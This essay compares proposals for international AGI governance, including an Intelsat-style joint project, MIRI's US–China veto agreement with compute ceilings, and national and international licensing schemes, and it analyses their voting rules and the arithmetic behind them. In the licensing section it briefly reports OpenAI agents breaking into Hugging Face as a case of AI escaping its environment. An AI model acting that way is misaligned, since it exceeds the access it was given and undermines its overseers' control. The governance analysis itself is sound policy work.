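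The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six founders agree. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that relies on a simple fact about curves. Let the secret be a number s, such as an encryption key, and choose random coefficients for

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points determine a curve of this type completely, so any six founders can work out f(0), which is s. Five points are compatible with every possible value of s, so five founders learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number.)

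The United States would hold one piece out of nine, and its 52% of the votes would not help it. But this protects a model only while it is stored. During training or use, the weights are normally decrypted inside the chips, where whoever controls the building might copy them. Preventing that would require hardware that enforces shared control.

### How the original Intelsat worked

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race. His government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private network serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build a global system with other nations.

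Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, attributes this speed partly to the small number of parties. The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

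Votes depended on expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to places like Hawaii raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%, but the agreement's annex lists 61.0%, and only the higher figure fits the rules. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing every founder's share in proportion. The United States would then still have 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, a guaranteed majority, whereas a starting share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%.

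On 14 important matters, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The United States, as the largest member, therefore needed about a third of the 39 points that the other members held. Britain and France together held 14.5, which was enough.

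The European members had 30.5 points and could block a decision if they all voted together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5. But for some of the 14 matters, the margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days without a decision, and those three could supply that. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat, whose system COMSAT managed, launched its first satellite in 1965. By 1969 its satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In COMSAT History's oral history *Abbott Washburn*, Washburn, the American negotiator, remembered the early organisation as "very much a creature of the United States".

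That changed in 1973, when a permanent agreement took effect. It needed the consent of two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the votes, according to a note in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). MacAskill's rule for major decisions has much the same form.

The permanent agreement capped any one member at 40% of the votes and ended the American veto. Under the voting article, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, a substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

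Competition then weakened Intelsat. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. They pushed prices down in rich countries, which lost interest in a shared system, and the end of the Cold War removed the US government's original motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Where the comparison fails

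Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology it could develop alone. But its terms would be much harder to repeat for AGI. The allies accepted American dominance in 1964 because they were promised new negotiations, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink before then. MacAskill's treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. AGI could instead make the American lead much larger. A government that controlled the strongest AI would have little reason to give up votes, so the allies would need their protections from the start.

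Intelsat's loss of its monopoly also did no harm, and it made calls cheaper for customers. But a rival to Intelsat for AGI could train a model that nobody can control, so the project would have to keep its monopoly for as long as that danger lasts.

Secrecy would also be harder to manage than it was for Intelsat, which gave its members free access to inventions and technical data while armed forces built separate systems for secret communications. Civilian and military uses of AGI would be harder to separate, since the same model might write software and plan cyberattacks. Governments are also starting from a weaker position, because private companies own nearly all the AI chips, whereas the US government controlled all the country's rockets in the 1960s.

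The United States now depends on foreign firms such as TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. This gives the allies one advantage they lacked in the 1960s, when they had no satellite technology that the Americans needed.

### MAGIC, CERN and an allied partnership

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), goes much further than MacAskill's. It would make one consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every state could join and share the benefits. The paper suggests banning all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium, a limit that about 130 Grace Blackwell chips could reach in 90 days under the first section's assumptions. The consortium would first try to match existing models with provably safe ones, and would build stronger ones only if it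 succeeded.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule for MAGIC and set political feasibility aside. Without a voting rule, readers can't tell whether one government could stop a training run or a majority could force one through, which is a very large gap for an institution with a worldwide monopoly. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, say that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, yet world leaders and AI experts would decide whether an advance is safe.

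Many people describe a joint project as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money. The cost of training clusters has risen in a similar way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the comparison fails because rivals can work together much more easily on particle physics, which has little military use. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

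Belfield prefers a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the cost and get access to the results. The United States would consult them but make the decisions itself, because Belfield expects it to reject any rule that would let it be outvoted. The partnership wouldn't ban private training runs, but it would get priority in buying the newest chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive rights to them.

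The allies would have less formal power than in MacAskill's plan, but they might have more influence over training. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and another frontier run. Each time, an ally could refuse to contribute. If the United States needed the ally's money or chips, refusing would give the ally more influence than a vote it could never win.

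### Would the United States join?

MacAskill's first argument is cost. He says that on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10%, the United States would pay 52/90 of the bill, or about $580 billion. That is much less than it would pay to fund the project alone, but far more than the government spends now, because American companies already raise huge sums for AI privately.

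A better argument for a joint project is that some foreign researchers, and some Americans, might agree to work for a project with several owners but refuse to help one government gain control of superintelligence.

The allies could also threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them. This would delay new clusters but leave existing ones running. Taiwan, which has the most leverage, isn't among the founders. Belfield points out that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, which makes a threat from Japan or South Korea hard to believe.

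MacAskill replies that weak threats may be enough, because the United States would give up little. He is probably right about the version in which the United States can win every vote, but it would need more persuasion if the founders had more real power to block decisions.

If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, they will care mainly about cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, they may give up far more for allied support. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in that case, but in January 2026 he considered the first outlook more probable. Leaders who believed in an intelligence explosion would also see more to gain from winning alone.

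### Power for nine states

The nine founding countries would hold 67% of the equity but have about 9% of the world's people. India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1% if it stayed outside in good standing. MacAskill admits that this is unjust but defends it as possibly the only way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

The injustice would be much more serious if the project came to rule the world. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) think this could happen after a fast enough intelligence explosion, since the project's AI could outmatch every other army and economy. They still prefer a coalition of democracies to a global vote. They argue that going from one ruler to governments that represent a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to everyone multiplies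 it by less than a hundred. This comparison covers only how many people have some representation, not what the majority might do to the people left out, whose main protection would be the project's promises.

They also offer a simple model of the risk of dictatorship. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to become an autocrat, and four leaders must agree before the project can turn autocratic, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But in Intelsat for AGI, one government makes all the ordinary decisions, so the risk in this model is 20% for those decisions. For major decisions, the United States would need the agreement of five other founders, so the risk would be tiny. Under the draft treaty, the risk would return to 20% whenever the United States held two-thirds of the votes.

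Even the low figures rest on the assumption that leaders turn authoritarian independently, but allies who rely on American protection might give in together. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the note, worries that similar political factions could win power in several democracies, and would prefer many separate centres of power to one project that can fail all at once. Private development offers some of that separation, but the companies then race each other.

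### Faster development, and China

Intelsat for AGI would speed up AI at first, because it would pay for much larger training runs. MacAskill accepts earlier AGI in return for a lead large enough for the project to slow down at dangerous moments, when even a few months could be valuable. But the lead would only make stopping possible, and the United States, whose votes alone would form an ordinary majority, would decide whether to stop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about an earlier plan for an American lead, which assumed that Washington would make safety a priority. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

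A lead is also worth less if the project provokes China into racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public, but think it could feel compelled to start. Beijing would probably see Intelsat for AGI as a reason to do so, because China could buy shares but never block the founders if they were united, and would lose all AI-related trade if it stayed out and kept training large models.

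Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret and because the project could show China its risk assessments before each training run. The first reassurance depends on the allies' power to refuse. In Belfield's proposed partnership they could complain or withdraw but not vote, and in MacAskill's they would have no vote on starting a training run. China would therefore have good reason to want its own veto.

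## A United States–China agreement in which each side holds a veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would give the United States and China identical vetoes. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in almost every field, to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods. Under the agreement, the two countries would use their joint control to prevent superintelligence rather than build it together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agreement's fifteen articles and defends each one.

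Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute, but left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. MIRI's draft specifies in much more detail who would decide what.

### A very low ceiling

The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Compute | Rule |
|---|---|
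| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. The imagined cluster of 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips from the first section would reach it in under three hours. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the lower limit in the last row would prevent anyone from changing them much.

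The ceiling is this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

The draft also requires developers to count operations as either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number, whichever is higher, so they gain nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

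Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and seven Grace Blackwell chips would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

The limit on cluster size reinforces the limit on training compute. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a hidden cluster just under the size limit would be very slow.

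### Approval for a mid-sized run

A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP has to go through several steps:

1. The government of the country where the run will take place reports it to a new Coalition Technical Body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access to the data.
2. American and Chinese inspectors visit the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
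3. Both inspectors approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

These rules apply in every member country. A French company that wanted to train a 10²³ FLOP model in Lyon would need permission from both the United States and China, and France would have no vote.

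Requiring two inspectors to agree is a rather poor way to judge whether a run is safe. If each inspector judged as well as a member of the nine-member board in the earlier example, the pair would approve 9% of unsafe runs and only 64% of safe ones. That board did better on both counts when approval took six votes. The stakes are lower here because the ceiling keeps all these runs small. But the inspectors also work for rival governments, and one could refuse a run simply to hold back a competitor.

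### Restrictions on research

Limiting compute alone would not hold AI at its present level, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer network design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

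The agreement would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered small clusters, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort this research into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish "prohibited" research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

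Each government would set up an agency to punish researchers who broke these rules. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe and suggest that countries consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Scher calls the difficulty of checking such a ban one of the plan's weak points. It is also hard to separate banned research from permitted research, because a better way to train a drug-discovery model may well work on a general one. The officials who classify research would therefore have a great deal of power over computer science.

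### What each veto can stop

An Executive Council governs the arrangement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. It sets the policy and the budget, appoints the Director-General who heads the technical body, and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Its decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

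If researchers found a training method that made even a run of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could immediately lower the ceiling to 10²³. The draft allows such emergency changes when waiting would be a security risk, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Either country could therefore restore the old ceiling by withholding approval.

If safety research goes well and the technical body proposes a ceiling of 10²⁵, either country can keep the current ceiling in place indefinitely. The emergency power does not apply, because waiting poses no security risk.

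| Proposal | Result if one country refuses |
|---|---|
| Lower the ceiling | An emergency cut lapses after 30 days |
| Raise the ceiling | The old ceiling remains |
| Start a run between the thresholds | The run does not start |
| Pause a run that looks dangerous | The run can continue |
| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection |
| Rule that a member broke the agreement | No ruling |

Scher and colleagues count it as a strength that the limits are hard to relax under short-term pressure. The same rule makes them just as hard to tighten by a formal vote. But one country could tighten them in practice by refusing every training run between the thresholds, which would lower the effective ceiling a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, for every member. The other country could retaliate in kind, which should discourage this.

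The fourth row looks like a drafting mistake. A pause order is a decision of the technical body, so on a literal reading the United States could veto an order to pause an American run and let the run continue. The drafters could fix this by letting either country order a pause and requiring both to agree before it ends.

### A fixed limit that loosens

The mutual veto treats tightening and relaxing alike only if technology stands still. With a fixed ceiling, every improvement in algorithms lets developers build a stronger model within the rules. If the threefold yearly gain continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of Grok 4's size after

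log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years

If the research ban slowed this to a threefold gain every two years, it would take about 11 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so the ban would have to slow the gains much more than that, or the two countries would have to keep agreeing to lower the ceiling. A country that wanted looser limits could refuse to lower it.

Some of this has probably happened already. The draft sets its ceiling slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025. Sixteen months of progress at the same rate would make a given amount of compute about 4.3 times as effective, so the ceiling would now have to be about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP to have the same effect. Anthropic has also disclosed that some of its 2026 frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to how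 dangerous a model is.

The limit on cluster size has the same problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one H100 could do in about two and a half years what sixteen do now. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would certainly be undesirable and might be impossible.

To address this, the paper proposes combining the research ban with emergency changes and regular tests of new models, which would show the technical body how much ability a given amount of compute can produce. These tests would probably detect gradual progress, but a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer might give no warning, as the paper acknowledges.

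### The earlier treaty

A different version of the plan accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same thresholds, but many more countries would share the power to decide.

Article III of the treaty proposed by *If Anyone Builds It* creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. All the treaty's parties also meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and the budget.

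| Decision | Earlier treaty | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change a technical limit | Majority of the Council | United States and China |
| Start a run between the thresholds | Agency, with silence counting as approval | Written approval from both countries |
| Exempt an activity from the limits | Two-thirds of the Council | Director-General, unless either country objects |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority of the Council | United States and China |
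| Amend the text | Every party | United States and China |

Under the earlier treaty, the Council first seeks consensus on a technical change. If it fails to reach consensus, it votes after 24 hours, and a majority of the members present and voting is enough. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the global training ceiling, and the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones.

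This makes the limits easier to tighten as algorithms improve, but also easier to abandon. Six countries could leave the text of the treaty's main purpose unchanged and still permit nearly everything it is meant to prevent by raising the ceiling to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Amending the treaty itself is far harder. *Article XIV*, from If Anyone Builds It, requires a third of the parties to support considering an amendment and then every party to accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but a single rejection within 90 days still defeats it, so the smallest party has the same veto as the United States. If the treaty had 191 parties, as many as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, an amendment would have only a 15% chance of passing.

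The two versions also differ in what happens when officials don't reply to an application. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets a run go ahead if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, although the applicant's government can appeal excessive delay. If an overworked agency forgot to give notice, runs would go ahead without review. The later agreement doesn't allow any run to start until two people have signed.

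The later agreement also gives the two governments more information. The earlier agency would keep the details of a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, but the later technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Two foreign governments could therefore learn the French company's code and data.

Scher and colleagues argue that the narrower Council reflects who holds power over AI, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. They are probably right that neither country would let six others set its AI policy. But the narrower Council also lets a country suspected of cheating block an inspection of its own site, which it could not do alone under the earlier treaty.

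### Breaches and the risk of war

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order an inspection, and if it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, demand that the country surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers.

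This procedure could work against a third country, but it could hardly work against either of the two main members. The Council needs consensus to find a violation, and the text does not exclude the accused country from the decision.

Five days could also be too long. The agreement leaves the large clusters in place, and at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, all the chips at Colossus 2 could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about five days. The authors recognise the worry that a country could break out quickly, but argue that strong monitoring and a willingness to act would be enough.

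A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Except in an emergency, it should first try trade restrictions, sanctions and similar measures. It must explain its action publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop when the threat ends. Other members promise not to treat a proper action as aggression. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* contains the same promise.

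Critics can fairly object that giving governments a legal reason to bomb one another's data centers makes war more likely. Scher and colleagues reply that a state facing extinction would act with or without permission, and that clear rules make an attack easier to predict and harder to misuse. Their co-author Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against a common threat.

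The reply is more convincing for small states than for large ones. The precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in each case stronger countries attacked one without nuclear weapons. If China found a secret American training run, the agreement would allow it to destroy the data center and oblige the United States not to retaliate. It is very hard to believe that China would attack or that the United States would accept it.

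If the United States or China violated the agreement, the more likely penalty would be the end of the agreement. Both countries would resume training, the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. Accusing the other side of a violation would therefore be riskier for China than for the United States.

A member can also leave openly, with 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable all its large clusters and AI chipmaking equipment, and it remains a possible target of Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are far harsher than those of the older arms treaties the paper cites. The paper also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

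### Countries without a seat

Most of the world would live under limits that two governments set. Other members could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join Council debates when invited, but they couldn't vote.

Scher and colleagues reply that a narrower halt would fail. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. They therefore think the ban has to cover everyone, but that only those two countries have to agree on it first.

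MIRI describes how the United States and China could bring in other countries. Members would get access to shared clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help and a discount on monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions, import bans on their AI services, and sabotage of prohibited projects. This pressure could probably bring in most countries, but joining under it is weak evidence that they consent to the rules.

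The proposal anticipates that the Council may grow to include other states with special leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have a strong case for joining, because the chip controls depend on their companies. But each new member would add another veto. If each member had an independent 80% chance of supporting a sensible change, the change would pass 64% of the time with two members and 33% of the time with five.

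The amendment rule creates a worse problem, because it would let the United States and China agree between themselves to build stronger AI while everyone else remained under the ban. Their rivalry makes this unlikely at first. Requiring some of the other members to consent to any amendment that relaxed the limits would help prevent this without slowing emergency tightening.

Scher and colleagues concede that central control of chips could help authoritarian governments, but think the current race is more dangerous. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Requiring two governments to agree would be a better check, though control would still rest with a small group.

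### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, as its own territory, so the draft models Taiwan's role on an existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan do the same under the AI agreement.

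This would solve the inspection problem fairly well, but the chip rules would need more work. Only parties to the agreement may own large AI clusters or make AI chips, and sales of chip-making machines to outsiders are normally refused. Taken literally, these rules would cut TSMC off from the Dutch machines it needs. If Taiwan counted as a member for this purpose, each transfer would need the Council's consensus, so China could block new equipment for Taiwan's most important industry.

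Protective Actions are even more sensitive. The draft forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory and bans permanent occupation. But the Council judges whether an action was proper, and can condemn one only by consensus. If China attacked a Taiwanese chip plant and claimed to have found a secret AI project, it could block any finding against itself. Taiwan would have good reason to want a separate guarantee, which the United States might offer and China would probably resist.

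### The cost of stopping

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would mean giving up the benefits of stronger models, hurt investors and end the American lead. In Scher's talk, Scher compares the ban to the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was roughly $10 billion, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large.

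The paper gives the same answer as Rodriguez, that people could keep using existing models. It adds that no government would accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. This argument depends on the 10% figure. In the 2023 survey the paper cites, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. A smaller chance could still justify a very expensive agreement. But the agreement's value depends on how much it would reduce the risk after allowing for secret projects and war, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

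The promise that people could keep using existing models has also become harder to keep. Scher and colleagues thought that the models available when they wrote didn't obviously need close supervision in use. They warned that once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to control how people ran it, which would take more intrusive monitoring. Andrea Miotti, who now heads the campaign group ControlAI, reports in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release that April because it could carry out cyberattacks. An agreement signed now would need rules for using such models, and the draft has few.

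### Prohibition or a joint project

In the same essay, Miotti calls an international prohibition on superintelligence the only solution. He wants the United States to ban it at home first and then negotiate with other countries. Countries in the agreement would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. He concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but points out that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. He also cites support from figures as different as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The essay gives no voting rule, so it leaves open who could lift the ban.

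MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the two vetoes and proposes reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

In his paper for Forethought, MacAskill tentatively calls a joint AGI project the best feasible option. He prefers it to a project led by the United Nations partly because it would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. He accepts that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict, which MIRI's two vetoes are meant to avoid.

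Much of this disagreement is about whether stronger AI would help make AI safe. If it would, a long ban could delay the safety research that the ban was meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues doubt that stronger AI would help, because safe models may be too weak to solve the problem and any that could solve it may not be trustworthy.

The proposed ban would be temporary. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of proven success in alignment research and a development project under worldwide monitoring, similar in some ways to MacAskill's. But the United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions had been met, so either could refuse and keep the ban in place if it expected to lose the race that followed.

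## A global licensing agency, and the record of the United Nations

Under MIRI's agreement, two governments would set the limits for everyone else. Other authors would give that decision to an agency that any state could join, and developers would need a licence from it before starting a large training run. They usually compare this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the comparison is loose. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check what happens to nuclear material, and leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators.

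### PauseAI's agency

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to halt the training of models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until developers know how to make them safe. It proposes a summit to produce a treaty that every UN member state would sign. The treaty would create an agency to approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters (the weights that training sets). The agency would also approve each finished model for use, after tests for dangerous abilities.

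The agency would have to refuse to license the strongest models unless their developers could guarantee safety. This tier covers models with more than 10¹² parameters, training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any model likely to surpass GPT-4. PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may never be possible, in which case the agency would never license these models.

The lower limit is only an example, but it would produce an enormous number of applications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable amount of data. A model with 1 billion parameters then needs

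6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One Grace Blackwell chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish that in about 33 hours.

PauseAI doesn't specify who would sit on the agency, how they would vote or whether any state would have a veto. Because it demands that every UN member sign, any one of 193 governments could prevent the agency from being created. The lack of a voting rule matters less while the agency refuses everything above GPT-4's level, but it would matter a great deal once a developer offered a plausible guarantee, because somebody would have to decide whether to believe it.

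### ControlAI's three licences

Miotti's campaign group takes a different route in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Several governments already have AI safety institutes, which test models but cannot forbid them. ControlAI would turn these institutes into independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
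| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centers above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Automatic approval unless the model becomes significantly more capable |

The compute licence would apply even to small installations. Its limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is the peak speed of forty Grace Blackwell chips, and Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a single full rack would need a licence. A data center exactly at the limit would take about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a low limit would let the regulator find chips long before anyone could combine enough of them for an illegal run, but it would also require licences for universities and companies that never train a large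 model.

When a developer rents its chips, both the developer and the owner would need a licence.

The regulator could refuse a training licence if the risk plan was inadequate. Even below the thresholds, nobody could build AI that surpasses people in general tasks, AI without a safety case, AI able to escape its designated environment, or AI that improves other AI. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and its models and face criminal charges. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would have violated the rule on escape. The ban on AI that improves other AI is so broad that, read literally, it would stop a developer from using a coding assistant to work on its next model.

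An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. ControlAI does not specify how the board's members would be appointed or how they would vote.

This scheme avoids a foreign veto over American licences because it involves no international decision. But that also means no other government could stop an American training run. The US regulator would be responsible for most of the world's AI compute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asks for something similar. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls on every country to license AI before both development and release, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This would give countries without large clusters some influence, though a company could still train a model and not sell it there.

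### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would link the national institutes. The compute thresholds in the international proposals it reviews vary widely, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Its own treaty would let the institutes set the threshold.

The institutes would then test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development and judge whether it posed an unacceptable risk. If it did, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The United States and China would both need to join. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and an international laboratory would get no exemption.

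The treaty has two conflicting standards for a refusal. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to them. If the tests were inconclusive, the run would stop under the first standard but not under the second.

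It also has no voting rule. By early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had institutes, and China had several bodies that did similar work. Suppose China named one of them, making eight, and each institute judged as well as a member of the nine-member board in the earlier example. The results would depend on who could stop a run:

| Who decides | Unsafe runs that proceed | Safe runs that proceed |
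|---|---|---|
| The institute in the developer's own country | 30% | 80% |
| A majority, with five approvals needed | 5.8% | 94% |
| All eight, so that any one can refuse | 0.007% | 17% |

A majority rule looks much the best, and it would deny every country a veto. Unfortunately, the top row is probably the most realistic. Scholefield and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to do the most revealing tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require security clearance and deep access to the model. The other seven institutes would have to accept its results, so all eight votes would rest on the judgement of one institute, which would answer to the government with the most to gain from the model.

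Each government would also enforce pauses on its own territory. If the other seven institutes voted to halt a training run in Texas, they would still need the US government to carry out the decision.

### Certifying countries instead of training runs

An earlier proposal is designed to put pressure on national governments, which would still make the decisions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or projects. To be certified, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips.

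A country that failed certification would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and if a country falls short, the US regulator can ban its airlines from operating in the United States.

States usually hope that somebody else will punish a country that breaks the rules. Trager and colleagues would certify only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law, so punishment would follow unless a government acted to prevent it. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those on trade and finance did better.

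No state could veto another's import rules, and certification wouldn't need a treaty. Certification would also protect commercial secrets better than MIRI's agreement, because foreign inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The organisation's board, modelled on the IAEA's, would include the leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society.

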